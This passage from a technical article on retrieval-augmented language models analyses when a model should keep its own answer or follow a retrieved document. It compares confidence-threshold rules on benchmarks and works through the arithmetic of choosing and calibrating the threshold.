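If the two rankings are largely unrelated, percentile comparison will choose each source about half the time. That is far from ideal for GPT-4o on TriviaQA, where the model answers 90.7% of questions correctly by itself. When exactly one of the two answers is right, it is the model's own answer about nine times out of ten. Keeping about half of the model's own answers would limit accuracy with wrong documents to roughly 50%, close to the 48.7% that Huang and colleagues measured.

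The same reasoning probably explains why the rule did so well in ClashEval's own results. ClashEval weighted the two kinds of conflict equally, so an ideal rule would have chosen each source half the time. The advantage disappeared when Huang and colleagues used ClashEval questions with equal numbers of right and wrong documents. GPT-4o mini's internal answer was then right in only about a fifth of conflicts, and percentile comparison lowered its score from 51.5 to 45.4. The rule can therefore keep too few internal answers when a model knows a subject well and too many when it knows little.

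### Results on other question sets

Other comparisons rank the rules differently. In *Trust or Abstain?*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested three of these rules with several small open-weight models. The table shows overall accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B, in percent.

| Question set | Ignoring every document | Following every document | InternalEval | ContextEval | Raw comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
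| ConFiQA | 31.2 | 57.0 | 45.4 | 39.2 | 55.1 |
| ConflictQA | 22.7 | 46.8 | 31.9 | 31.7 | 47.0 |
| ConflictBank | 23.5 | 69.4 | 61.2 | 58.9 | 69.6 |
| TriviaQA | 80.8 | 57.1 | 78.8 | 75.4 | 68.8 |
| Natural Questions | 41.3 | 46.7 | 49.6 | 45.9 | 51.7 |

On the first three sets, the documents were right far more often than the model. Raw comparison favours the document, which helped there, but it scored about the same as following every document, within two points. On TriviaQA, where the model could answer most questions correctly on its own, InternalEval was the best of the three rules but still scored lower than ignoring the documents. A rule clearly beat both always following the documents and always ignoring them only on Natural Questions.

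The ranking also depends on how accuracy is measured. Zhu and colleagues also averaged accuracy over the two kinds of conflict, as ClashEval does. ContextEval then came first on ConflictBank, with 76.0% against 64.3% for raw comparison, although it had the lowest overall accuracy of the three.

The ranking of the rules changes again in fact-checking, where the model decides whether a claim is true or false. Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, gave each claim both correct and incorrect evidence. With GPT-4o mini, ContextEval scored 61.1%, ContextConf 56.3%, InternalEval 54.5% and token-probability comparison 54.3%. InternalConf came last with 48.0%, slightly worse than chance.

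InternalConf's accuracy was 48.4% with correct evidence and 47.6% with incorrect evidence, so the evidence made almost no difference. For Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, both figures were 34.3%. A likely reason is that a model choosing between two verdicts usually gives its preferred one a probability above 0.5. A threshold at or near 0.5 would then keep the model's own answer almost every time, which would be a fault of the threshold rather than the confidence score.

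ContextEval also scored higher than InternalEval on Qwen3-32B, a newer open-weight model (61.5% to 56.0%). On Gemini 2.5 Flash it scored lower (47.2% to 52.9%), and ContextEval's accuracy was lower with correct evidence (38.7%) than with incorrect evidence (55.6%). Some of these results may reflect formatting problems more than judgement. Mistral-7B scored only 4.7% with InternalEval, which is unlikely on a two-way choice unless most of the replies were unusable.

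### What the rules leave out

InternalConf chooses a source without evaluating the document. In the library example, it would return 1932 whether the 1937 date came from the town's own records or from a joke on a forum. This can also do harm when the model's confidence is below the threshold. In ClashEval's olanzapine example, GPT-4o rejected the 300 mg dose when it could evaluate the page. Under InternalConf, a low score for the model's own answer would lead to accepting that dose as readily as the correct one. InternalEval has the same weakness because it too checks only the internal answer.

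Neither ContextConf nor ContextEval measures the model's confidence in its own answer. But ContextEval lets the model apply its own knowledge to the document's claims, which may be why it does better than ContextConf in most of these tests. The comparison rules use a score for each answer, but they don't evaluate the document's source or reasoning.

None of the six rules allows for both answers being wrong. In the library example, the model rejected both dates, but InternalEval still returned 1937 and ContextEval returned 1932. For this reason, Zhu and colleagues criticise methods that choose between sources. They argue that a system should estimate separately whether each answer is right, so that it can decline to answer when neither seems reliable. Situated faithfulness doesn't reward declining, because a refusal scores no better than a mistake.

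The rules also have no direct input for how often the documents are right. Pham and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, show why this matters for any rule that stays fixed. If a rule's accuracy with right documents and its accuracy with wrong ones stay the same, its overall accuracy is a straight line:

accuracy = (share of right documents × true-context accuracy) + (share of wrong documents × false-context accuracy)

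A rule that does well with right documents and badly with wrong ones has a steep line, and a more sceptical rule has a flatter one. Where two lines cross, the better choice changes. Applied to GPT-4o mini's averages on Huang and colleagues' six sets, the formula gives this order:

| Share of documents that are right | Most accurate choice |
|---|---|
| Below about 23% | Ignore every document |
| About 23% to 68% | InternalConf |
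| About 68% to 83% | ContextEval |
| Above about 83% | Plain document prompting |

The boundaries come from averages over very different question sets, so they would differ for any single task. But they show that InternalConf's lead depends on half the benchmark's documents being wrong. If nine in ten were right, plain prompting would be correct about 85% of the time and InternalConf about 78%.

Pham and Tran checked the prediction on GRACE, a benchmark that pairs the same question with different sets of facts from a knowledge graph (a database of linked facts). They ran thirteen existing methods, but not the six rules described here, and none did well with both right and wrong facts. Each method's score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining to answer. On Qwen3.5-35B, methods that follow the supplied facts or let the model weigh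 them implicitly scored between 64 and 72 when the facts were right and between −57 and −74 when they were wrong.

Choosing well between two conflicting answers therefore requires evidence about each source and an estimate of how often the documents are right in that setting. InternalConf uses evidence about only one source and can account for document quality only through its threshold. A designer who expects most documents to be right can raise the threshold, so the model overrides a document only when its confidence in its own answer is very high.

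## What determines the best threshold

The best threshold depends on how accurate the model's own answers and the document's answers are at each level of confidence.

### The basic rule

Take all the questions on which the model's internal answer has a confidence score of c. Let p(c) be the share of those internal answers that are right, and q(c) the share of context answers that are right on the same questions. Keeping the internal answer gives an accuracy of p(c), and following the document gives q(c). The better choice is therefore:

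keep the internal answer if p(c) > q(c)

Suppose 100 questions all have a score of 0.7. The internal and context answers are both right on 40 of them, only the internal answer is right on 25, only the context answer on 15, and neither on 20. Then p is 0.65 and q is 0.55, so keeping the internal answers gives 10 more correct answers than using the context answers. This gain is the difference between the 25 and the 15. Dong, Qin and Shah (2026), in *Know Before You Fetch*, call the 25% the harm rate of retrieval and the 15% its rescue rate.

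The value of q depends on both the share of documents that are right and how well the model reads them. For GPT-4o mini with plain document prompting on ClashEval, q would be only about 0.71 if 80% of the documents were right.

In the simplest case, q is the same at every level of confidence. If the confidence scores are also calibrated, p(c) equals c, and the best threshold is q. For example, when context answers are right 80% of the time, the model should override them only if its confidence is above 0.8. In Huang and colleagues' benchmark, half the documents are wrong at every level of confidence, so q stays close to 0.5, and the default threshold of 0.5 would be best if the scores were calibrated. In a real search system, q may be far from 0.5 or vary with confidence.

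If the scores are miscalibrated, the best threshold is the score at which the model's actual accuracy reaches q. For example, if the documents are right half the time, and the model is right half the time when its score is 0.75, the best threshold is 0.75. The scores only have to be accurate enough to show which side of the cut-off a probability falls on, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out for a closely related rule. If the cut-off is 80%, it makes no difference whether an answer has an 88% or a 96% chance of being right.

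Sometimes no useful threshold exists. The best policy is to follow every document if the model's accuracy stays below q even at its highest confidence scores, and to ignore them all if accuracy stays above q even at the lowest scores. If accuracy rises above q and then falls below it again as confidence increases, no single threshold gives the best policy.

### Two tasks with the same confidence scores

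A model could have identical confidence scores on two tasks of 1,000 questions each and be well calibrated on task A, but overconfident on task B because it answers fewer questions correctly there.

| Confidence | Questions | Right internal answers, task A | Right internal answers, task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 400 | 360 (90%) | 240 (60%) |
| 0.6 | 300 | 180 (60%) | 120 (40%) |
| 0.3 | 300 | 90 (30%) | 60 (20%) |

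The next table shows how many final answers are correct at each possible threshold if context answers are right either 50% or 80% of the time, regardless of the model's confidence.

| Threshold | Internal answers kept | A, documents 50% right | B, documents 50% right | A, documents 80% right | B, documents 80% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | All | 630 | 420 | 630 | 420 |
| 0.3 to just under 0.6 | Scores of 0.6 and 0.9 | 690 | 510 | 780 | 600 |
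| 0.6 to just under 0.9 | Scores of 0.9 | 660 | 540 | 840 | 720 |
| 0.9 or higher | None | 500 | 500 | 800 | 800 |

When half the documents are right, a threshold of 0.5 is the best possible for task A and gives 690 correct answers. On task B, it gives 510, while 0.7 would give 540. When 80% of the documents are right, 0.5 is too low for both tasks. It gives 780 correct answers on task A, where 840 are possible, and 600 on task B, where following every document would give 800.

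On task B, the model's accuracy is two-thirds of its confidence score in every group. The best threshold is therefore 1.5 times the documents' accuracy, because at that score the model is right as often as the documents are. If the documents are right half the time, the threshold is 0.75. If they are right 80% of the time, it would be 1.2, which is higher than any possible score, so the model should always follow the document.

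For each group of questions that a bad threshold puts on the wrong side, the number of correct answers lost is the group's size multiplied by the gap between p and q. On task B with 80% of the documents right, a threshold of 0.5 wrongly keeps 400 answers that are 20 points less accurate than the document's and 300 that are 40 points less accurate, which loses 80 plus 120, or 200, correct answers. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) prove the general form of this result in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* It implies that a slightly wrong threshold usually loses few correct answers, since p and q are nearly equal for the questions close to it.

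Difficulty changes the best threshold only if it also changes the calibration or the accuracy of the context answers. Task B is harder than task A, with 42% of internal answers right instead of 63%, but it needs a higher threshold because the model is overconfident on it. A third task could have calibrated scores of 0.9 on 100 questions, 0.6 on 300 and 0.3 on 600. The model would answer only 45% of them correctly by itself, but with half the documents right, the best threshold would still be 0.5, as on task A. A calibrated model has lower scores on a harder task, so the same threshold sends more questions to the document.

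Because the scores in the example take only three values, thresholds of 0.6 and 0.85 lead to the same decisions. When real scores cluster on a few values, two tasks can appear to have different best thresholds even though a single threshold would work equally well for both.

### How calibration differs between tasks

Dong and colleagues' measurements suggest that the contrast between tasks A and B is realistic. They scored Qwen3-8B's answers by token probability on three question sets, without documents. The model answered 54.1% of TriviaQA questions correctly, 23.7% of Natural Questions and 14.7% of MS MARCO, a set of search queries. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.334, 0.646 and 0.728, respectively. If all the error was overconfidence, the average score was about 0.88 on every set, while accuracy fell by nearly 40 points. They had first rescaled the raw scores to run from 0 to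 1, which affects the size of the errors, so these figures don't show how overconfident the original probabilities were.

Fitting a calibrator to labelled questions reduced the ECE to between 0.021 and 0.061, but it changed no decisions in the 50 combinations of setting and signal checked. The thresholds had already been tuned to the data, and the calibrator preserved the order of the scores, so the same questions fell above the threshold before and after. Calibration makes a difference when a designer sets the threshold without tuning it, for instance by using an estimate of q directly.

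Calibration can greatly change a system's behaviour when the threshold is fixed in advance. In *Evaluating Confidence-Gated Retrieval with Matched Trajectory Replay*, Chhikara (2026) tested a system that answers if the model's stated confidence is at least 0.7 and otherwise reads another batch of passages, up to three batches. If confidence is still below 0.7 after the third batch, the system gives no answer. Chhikara applied this rule to the same stored answers with both raw and calibrated scores, for three open-weight models on two sets of questions that require combining several facts.

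Calibration raised the accuracy of the answers the system gave by 16 to 41 percentage points across all six combinations, but the system answered fewer questions. The share of all questions answered correctly rose by 4 to 15 points on HotpotQA and fell by 3 to 17 points on MuSiQue. The most extreme case was Mistral Small 4 on MuSiQue. With raw scores, it answered almost every question and got 15.9% right. With calibrated scores, it answered only 7.3% of the questions and got 3.3% of all questions right. Reading all three batches every time and always answering would have got 54.9% right.

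Calibration had improved the estimate of p, but the rule compared p with a fixed threshold of 0.7 rather than with the accuracy that further reading would bring. Chhikara concludes that deciding whether to retrieve requires a separate estimate of how much retrieval would help. Similarly, deciding whether to switch requires an estimate of q as well as p.

### How the source of documents changes the choice

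Dong and colleagues also ran Qwen3-8B on the same TriviaQA questions with two sources of documents. One was a small pool of passages for each question, which usually contained the answer, and the other was an index of 3.5 million Wikipedia passages. The model's internal answers and their scores were the same in both cases, so only the context answers could change the best rule.

A threshold suited to one document collection can be wrong for another, even with the same model and questions. With one passage from the pools, accuracy was 77.7%. With one passage from Wikipedia, it was 52.1%, slightly lower than the 54.1% the model reached without a passage. The researchers then chose the most accurate confidence rule that used an average of at most two passages per question. This rule skipped retrieval for 19% of the questions with the pools and 61% with Wikipedia. The larger Qwen3-32B, which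 answered 68.2% of the questions correctly without documents, skipped retrieval for 86% of them with Wikipedia. These rules could also choose between one passage and five, so the percentages don't translate directly into thresholds for a switch.

### Chow's rule and the cost of using a document

The comparison between p and q is older than language models. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), by C. Chow, describes an optimal rule for when a pattern-recognition system should refuse to classify an input. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states the rule this way. If the penalty is 1 for a mistake and d for a refusal, the system should refuse whenever its most likely answer has a probability of 1 − d or less. With a refusal penalty of 0.2, it should answer only when it is more than 80% sure.

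When its confidence is low, a confidence switch follows the document instead of refusing to answer. If the document's answer is right 80% of the time, following it leads to an expected 0.2 mistakes, which gives the same threshold of 0.8. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, extended the idea to systems that hand difficult cases to a human expert whose accuracy varies from case to case. They prove that the system should hand over a case whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model is.

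Jitkrittum and colleagues add a price for handing over. They study cascades, in which a small model answers first and a larger, slower one takes over some of the inputs. Their Proposition 3.1, with the document's answer in place of the larger model's, gives this rule:

follow the document if q(c) − p(c) > k

Let p be the probability that the model's internal answer is right, q the probability that the document is right, and k the penalty for using the document, measured in mistakes. Compared with keeping the internal answer, using the document changes the expected number of mistakes by p − q and adds the penalty k. The total is therefore lowest when the system uses the document exactly when p − q + k is negative. If the confidence scores are calibrated and q is the same for every question, the best threshold is q − k. For example, if documents are right 80% of the time and the penalty for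 using one is 0.05 mistakes, the threshold drops from 0.80 to 0.75.

k is usually zero for a switch, but for a retrieval gate it accounts for the search and the extra reading. Sah and colleagues write the gate's rule in the same form, with a weight that sets how much accuracy the designer would give up to save resources.

A limit on the number of searches has the same effect as a penalty on each search. On task A with 80% of the documents right, the system searches for 600 questions at the best threshold without a limit. If it can make only 300 searches, it should use them on the questions with a score of 0.3, where the document helps most. A threshold of 0.5 does this and gives 780 correct answers. Any penalty k between 0.2 and 0.5 per search would lead to the same choice.

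These results assume that the system has the true probabilities. According to the survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), Chow's rule is not appropriate when the confidence scores are inexact estimates, which a language model's scores always are. A designer has to estimate p and q from labelled questions.

### When some mistakes cost more than others

So far, a wrong answer has counted as equally bad whether it came from the model or from the document, which isn't always realistic. If strangers can edit the documents, an operator may consider repeating a planted falsehood worse than a mistake by the model itself. A shop that answers customers from its official price list may instead prefer repeating an occasional error in the list to contradicting it.

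Let a be the cost of a wrong internal answer and b the cost of a wrong context answer. The expected cost is a × (1 − p) if the system keeps its own answer and b × (1 − q) if it follows the document. Choosing the lower cost gives:

keep the internal answer if p(c) > 1 − (b / a) × (1 − q(c))

This follows the general form of Chow's rule in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021), which compares expected losses instead of error rates. With calibrated scores and documents that are right 80% of the time, the best threshold moves as follows:

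| Cost of a wrong document answer, relative to a wrong internal answer | Best threshold |
|---|---|
| Half as much | 0.9 |
| The same | 0.8 |
| Twice as much | 0.6 |
| 2.5 times as much | 0.5 |

In the last case, 0.5 is the right threshold, although it was too low for task A. If a wrong internal answer carries a penalty of 1 unit, the total penalty is 310 units at a threshold of 0.5 and 340 at 0.7, even though 0.7 gives 60 more correct answers.

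### When confidence alone is enough

The accuracy of retrieved documents usually varies with the model's confidence. A model is likely to be unsure about obscure subjects, and good documents on those subjects may also be scarce. The best threshold is then the confidence at which p and q are equal, which can differ noticeably from the average accuracy of the context answers. Suppose the scores on task A stay calibrated but q rises with confidence c, so that q = 0.2 + 0.6c. The best threshold is 0.5, even though the context answers are right 58% of the time.

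Jitkrittum and colleagues give a condition under which a rule can rely on confidence in the first answer alone. The condition is that ranking the questions by p, the chance that the first answer is right, gives the same order as ranking them by p − q, where q is the chance that the second answer is right. A threshold on p then does as well as the best possible rule, whatever share of questions the system hands over (Lemma 4.1). A constant q meets this condition because subtracting the same number from every p leaves the order unchanged. A switch with a single threshold needs only a weaker condition, that p − q is negative below the threshold and positive above it.

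The condition fails when the second source is excellent on some subjects and poor on others. Suppose a system has good documents on medicine and bad ones on sport. It receives 500 medical questions, on which its confidence is 0.6, and 500 sports questions, on which its confidence is 0.4, and both scores are calibrated. Answers based on the documents are right for 90% of the medical questions and 20% of the sports questions, or 55% overall.

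| Policy | Medicine | Sport | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 0.55 | Keeps its own answers: 300 | Follows documents: 100 | 400 |
| Keep every internal answer | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| Follow every document | 450 | 100 | 550 |
| Follow documents on medicine only | 450 | 200 | 650 |

Setting the threshold to the average accuracy of the context answers gives the worst result in the table, because the model then ignores the documents where they are good and follows them where they are bad.

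Jitkrittum and colleagues demonstrated this failure with two image classifiers. The first was trained on all the categories of ImageNet, a standard image collection. The second was trained on all the dog pictures and a varying share of the rest. When that share was 100%, using only the first model's confidence to decide when to pass a picture to the second worked about as well as comparing both models' confidence. When it was only 2% or 4%, the comparison was clearly more accurate, because the simpler rule often sent pictures of other things to the dog specialist.

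That remedy may not work for retrieved documents. The comparison worked because the specialist's confidence indicated where it was competent, but a language model's confidence in a context answer is a weak indicator of whether the answer is right. Information about the subject or the source would be a better guide to q.

The condition requires confidence to rank questions by how much retrieval helps, and two studies measured how well it does this. Among questions where reading one passage changed whether the answer was right, Dong and colleagues found that low confidence distinguished improvements from harm with an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.74. For the step from one passage to five, the AUROC was only 0.44 to 0.58. The model's confidence in its unaided answer therefore helps to decide whether to use documents but hardly helps to decide how many. Sah and colleagues used stated confidence to predict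 which questions retrieval would improve, and found an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.63 for GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. Confidence gives some indication of when retrieval will help these models, but a threshold based on it will still select the wrong source for many questions.

Jitkrittum and colleagues identify two further cases in which confidence can mislead. When the labels in a data set are partly random, both models do badly on the affected inputs, so passing those inputs to the second model wastes computation without improving accuracy. This does no harm to a switch that already has both answers. A difference between the data used to develop a system and the data it later receives is more serious, because the confidence scores may no longer mean what they did, and a threshold that was right during development can then be wrong in use.

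### What moves the threshold

The best threshold depends on the following quantities.

| Change | Effect on the best threshold | Typical reasons for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Context answers become more accurate | Rises | A better search system, a more reliable collection, a model that reads documents more accurately |
| The model becomes more overconfident | Rises | A different subject, model, prompt or type of confidence score |
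| The model becomes more underconfident | Falls | The same |
| Document accuracy comes to depend on the model's confidence | Moves to where p and q cross; there may be several such points or none | A collection that covers some subjects much better than others |
| Using a document becomes more expensive, or the system can afford fewer searches | Falls | Slower or costlier retrieval, a tighter budget |
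| Wrong document answers become more costly than wrong internal ones | Falls | Documents that outsiders can edit |
| Wrong internal answers become more costly than wrong document ones | Rises | A duty to answer from official documents |

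## How far the best threshold moves in practice

Huang and colleagues varied the InternalConf threshold from 0 to 1 for GPT-4o mini and measured situated faithfulness on each of their six question sets. No single threshold was best on all six. The share of right documents can't explain this, because every question came with one right document and one wrong one. The remaining explanations are that the model's confidence matched its accuracy better on some sets than others, that it read the documents in some sets more accurately, or that the differences were due to chance.

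### Three points on each curve

At a threshold of 0, the score equals closed-book accuracy, and at a threshold of 1, the model follows every document. The table shows scores in percent at these two thresholds and at the default of 0.5. The last column is approximate because it uses results from plain document prompting.

| Question set | Calibration error (ECE) | Threshold 0 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 1 |
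|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 7.7 | 81.7 | 83.3 | 54.2 |
| RedditQA | 15.8 | 80.7 | 80.9 | 54.3 |
| NaturalQA | 15.6 | 62.0 | 66.7 | 49.5 |
| PopQA | 11.7 | 56.7 | 67.0 | 54.4 |
| FreshQA | 11.6 | 53.0 | 61.0 | 49.3 |
| ClashEval | 25.9 | 20.0 | 42.6 | 48.7 |

How much a wrong threshold hurts performance depends on whether it is too low or too high. On TriviaQA, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0 reduces performance by 1.6 percentage points, while raising it to 1 reduces performance by about 29. On ClashEval, lowering it to 0 reduces performance by 22.6 points, while raising it to 1 improves performance by about 6. A very high threshold that suits ClashEval would therefore greatly reduce performance on TriviaQA.

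Differences in reading accuracy can explain only a small part of how far the best threshold moves. Across the six sets, between 48.7% and 54.4% of GPT-4o mini's answers were right when it followed the documents. If its confidence scores were perfectly calibrated, that range would shift the best threshold by no more than about 0.06.

Calibration is a better explanation, at least for ClashEval, where the error was largest. When Huang and colleagues tuned the threshold on separate questions, accuracy with right documents rose from 64.6% to 75.6%, while accuracy with wrong documents stayed at about 21%. The tuned threshold must have been higher than 0.5, and almost all the internal answers it discarded must have been wrong answers in which the model was too confident. Situated faithfulness rose by 5.7 points on ClashEval, but changed by less than a point on four of the other sets and fell by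 1.9 points on NaturalQA.

Chance could account for some of the differences between those other sets. Suppose the model always reads its documents correctly. Keeping a correct internal answer then gives two correct final answers, one with each document, while following the documents gives only one. Raising the threshold past a question's score therefore adds one correct answer if the internal answer was wrong and removes one if it was right. With 300 questions and 600 final answers, each such change moves the score by only 0.17 points.

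Near the best threshold, these steps tend to cancel out and the curve is almost flat. Suppose 30 questions have scores between 0.5 and 0.7, and the model's underlying accuracy on such questions is 50%. If it happens to answer 18 of the 30 correctly, a threshold of 0.5 scores one point higher than 0.7. If it answers only 12 correctly, 0.7 scores one point higher. Two question sets could therefore have measured best thresholds 0.2 apart by chance alone.

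### Differences between subjects

ClashEval allows a comparison of six subjects within one benchmark. Wu and colleagues grouped questions by the probability a model assigned to its unaided answer, then measured how often the model followed the retrieved page in each group. The slopes of the fitted lines ranged from −0.1 to −0.45. At −0.45, a 10-point rise in the model's probability went with a 4.5-point fall in how often it followed the page. This rate fell a good deal with rising confidence for questions about dates, and much less for questions about news.

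These slopes describe how models behave when they see a page, so they don't show which threshold would be most accurate. They also depend on the prompt. GPT-4 followed the page less often, and its confidence had more effect on whether it did, when the prompt invited it to use its own judgement than when the prompt told it to follow the page strictly.

Wu and colleagues' averages for each subject, shown in the table for GPT-4o, are more useful for estimating thresholds. The last column is a rough estimate of the best threshold if context answers are right half the time. It also assumes that the model's accuracy is a fixed fraction of its confidence, as on task B in the previous section.

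| Subject | Accuracy without a page | Average probability | Accuracy with a correct page | Estimated best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports records | 62.8% | 0.50 | 92.1% | 0.40 |
| Drug dosages | 57.8% | 0.82 | 86.3% | 0.71 |
| Dates | 54.0% | 0.77 | 99.0% | 0.72 |
| Places | 57.5% | 0.88 | 92.5% | 0.76 |
| Names | 44.5% | 0.85 | 99.0% | 0.95 |
| News | 8.8% | 0.47 | 97.1% | None; always follow the page |

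Two averages don't show how accuracy changes with confidence, so the individual estimates could be well off. But they span a wide range, mostly because calibration differs between tasks. GPT-4o was underconfident about sports records by 13 points and overconfident about names by 40. It was almost as accurate on places as on sports records, but its average probability was 0.88 for places and 0.50 for records, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the pattern.

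The best threshold for the same subject can also differ between models. Llama-3's average probability on sports records was 0.76, but only 37.7% of its answers were right. The same calculation gives a best threshold of about 1, compared with 0.40 for GPT-4o.

A newer system shows a similar contrast, although the test involved no documents. In *Jev-ToM*, Chung, Chan and colleagues (2026) tested Jev, a model that chooses from a fixed list of options and returns a probability for each, on nine benchmarks about what people know, believe or feel. On two of them, ToMATO and SimpleToM, Jev gave its chosen answer a probability of at least 0.9 on about 47% of questions. Of those answers, 1.8% were wrong on ToMATO and 34.9% on SimpleToM. If a document's answer were right 80% of the time, it would be better to keep Jev's confident answers on ToMATO and use the document's answers on SimpleToM.

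### Separate thresholds for each type of question

An earlier system, described in *When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022), also used a different threshold for each type of question, but applied it to the popularity of the question's subject instead of the model's confidence. The system measured popularity by monthly Wikipedia page views and retrieved a passage only if the page views were below the threshold.

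They built PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions covering 16 types of relation, such as a film's director or a place's country. For each type, they tried every threshold on 75% of the questions and tested the best one on the remaining 25%. They repeated this with 100 random splits.

Models were clearly better at naming the directors of popular films than of obscure ones. Their accuracy on questions about countries showed no such trend with popularity, probably because they could often guess the country from the name. Low popularity is therefore a good reason to retrieve a passage for a question about a film's director, but a weaker one for a question about a country.

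Retrieval could also replace a right answer with a wrong one. When asked who directed the film *Black*, GPT-3 correctly named Sanjay Leela Bhansali. The search system then returned a page about a director called Noel Black, and GPT-3 gave his name instead. With one of the search systems, retrieval harmed the answer in this way on 10% of questions and corrected a wrong answer on 17%. The passage contained the right answer in 14% of the harmful cases, compared with 88% of the helpful ones.

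The best threshold also changed with the size of the model. With a keyword search system, the strongest GPT-3 model retrieved passages for about 40% of questions, while the smallest models retrieved them almost every time. The small models could answer so few questions from memory that retrieval was nearly always the better choice.

The best system reached 46.5% accuracy, 5.3 points above the best method that treated every question alike. Mallen and colleagues set a separate threshold for each relation type, so this gain doesn't show how much separate thresholds improve on a single shared one. Their results are from 2022, and newer models may not need retrieval for many of the questions where GPT-3 did.

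### The same threshold in different models

Sah and colleagues tested a retrieval gate more recently, using one threshold per model for all tasks. They ran three models under three policies on 500 questions from each of six question sets, for a total of 27,000 runs. The policies were never retrieving, always retrieving, and using the gate, which fetched up to five passages when the model's stated confidence was below the threshold.

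Each model used the threshold that gave the best answers on separate development questions, which was 1.0 for GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash and 0.9 for Claude Sonnet 5. At 1.0, the gate skips retrieval only if the model states complete certainty. GPT-5.5 rarely did, so the system retrieved passages for 98.5% of its questions. At the same threshold, the system retrieved passages for 62.8% of Gemini's questions. For Claude, it did so for 75.9% of questions at 0.9, and a simulation suggests this would have been 99.9% at 1.0.

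All three models had the same questions and documents, so these differences come from how each model uses the confidence scale. A gate that retrieves selectively with one model can retrieve almost every time with another model at the same threshold.

Gemini's results also show how much the value of retrieval varies between tasks. The table gives its F1 scores, which measure the word overlap between the model's answer and the reference answer on a scale from 0 to 1.

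| Question set | Questions sent to retrieval | Never retrieve | Always retrieve | Gate at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 19.0% | 0.756 | 0.742 | 0.765 |
| Natural Questions | 45.4% | 0.319 | 0.415 | 0.368 |
| HotpotQA | 58.4% | 0.549 | 0.589 | 0.600 |
| SQuAD | 84.2% | 0.219 | 0.458 | 0.441 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 84.8% | 0.530 | 0.505 | 0.552 |
| MuSiQue | 84.8% | 0.256 | 0.292 | 0.330 |

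On TriviaQA, the gate skipped retrieval for 81% of questions and did slightly better than always retrieving. On Natural Questions, it skipped retrieval for 54.6% and scored 0.046 lower than always retrieving, a statistically significant difference. Gemini's confidence was already at its maximum on most of those questions, although its answers were often poor and the passages would have helped. Raising the threshold further would therefore mean retrieving every time, so the best policy for Natural Questions was to have no gate.

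Averaged over all models and question sets, the gate scored 0.483, compared with 0.467 for always retrieving and 0.401 for never retrieving. It fetched 20.4% fewer passages than always retrieving, but used 28.2% more tokens because of the extra call for a confidence score. Of the 18 combinations of model and question set, the gate was significantly better than always retrieving in only two and significantly worse in one, Gemini on Natural Questions.

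At least one of the two improvements can't be mainly due to the threshold. On Natural Questions, GPT-5.5 scored 0.034 higher with the gate, but the gate skipped retrieval for only 1.2% of questions, which could raise the average score by at most 0.012. The rest of the improvement must come from other differences between the two policies, such as their prompts, or from randomness in the model's answers.

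A simulation by Sah and colleagues avoids this problem by choosing between stored answers from the two fixed policies. With a threshold of 1.0, Gemini scored 0.500 while using passages for 62.6% of questions. Its average for always retrieving, calculated from the table, is also 0.500. The comparison is inexact because the simulation left out the few replies without a usable confidence score, but it suggests that the threshold cut Gemini's searches by more than a third without improving its answers. Across all three models, always choosing the better stored answer would have scored 0.523, so better selection could still raise quality.

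### Moving a rule to another question set

Moskvoretskii and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that thresholds need not be set separately for each task. They fitted retrieval rules to uncertainty scores on each of their six question sets, then applied each rule to the other five. Answer accuracy usually fell by less than 4% of its original value (a 4% fall would take accuracy from 50% to 48%). With 500 questions per set, a change of that size in any one test could easily be due to chance. The mean loss was 1.35% for the average token probability, one of the simplest scores.

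The rules got worse at detecting whether the model already knew the answer and triggered more searches. Final accuracy barely changed because many of these mistakes had little effect. On several question sets, the original rules already retrieved passages for more than 90% of questions, so moving such a rule between two tasks where documents usually help changes few decisions. On MuSiQue, accuracy was 10.6% without retrieval and 10.0% with it, so even a very bad rule could do little harm.

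Averages can also hide a few large losses in accuracy when a rule fitted to one dataset is used on another. TriviaQA was the only other set where always retrieving lowered accuracy, from 63.6% to 61.0%, and the rules fitted to it retrieved far less often. One of them, based on a score called mean pointwise mutual information, retrieved passages for only 2% of TriviaQA questions. On SQuAD, retrieval raises accuracy from 17.6% to 31.2%. If the TriviaQA rule also retrieved for only 2% of SQuAD questions, accuracy would be more than 40% lower than with retrieval.

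If four other transfers caused no loss, this one failure would produce an average loss of nearly 9%. Moskvoretskii and colleagues report an average loss of 8.2% for this score on SQuAD, which fits that explanation, although they don't give the results of the individual transfers. A threshold borrowed from another task is therefore riskiest when documents help on one of the two tasks and help little or not at all on the other.

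## Setting a threshold for one task

A designer can't know in advance how accurate the model is at each confidence score on a new task, or how accurate its answers from the documents are. Both have to come from labelled questions. The procedure has six steps:

1. Collect questions from the task, with reference answers.
2. For each question, record the internal answer, its confidence score and the context answer, and mark both answers right or wrong.
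3. Match the share of wrong documents to the share expected in use.
4. Calculate the accuracy of the switch at a range of thresholds. Include one so low that the model keeps every answer and one so high that it follows every document.
5. Choose the threshold on one part of the questions and measure its accuracy on another.
6. Check the threshold again when the model, the prompt or the source of documents changes.

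Only step 2 needs the model. The rest is arithmetic on stored answers, so trying more thresholds takes almost no extra computation. Thresholds that fall between the same two neighbouring scores lead to the same decisions. A few dozen candidates are usually enough. Dong and colleagues used 41, spaced so that about the same number of questions fell between each threshold and the next.

For step 5, they split the questions into five parts, chose a threshold on four, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until they had tested on every part. Copies of a question have to stay in the same part. If a question appears once with a right document and once with a wrong one, both versions also have to stay together, because they share an internal answer.

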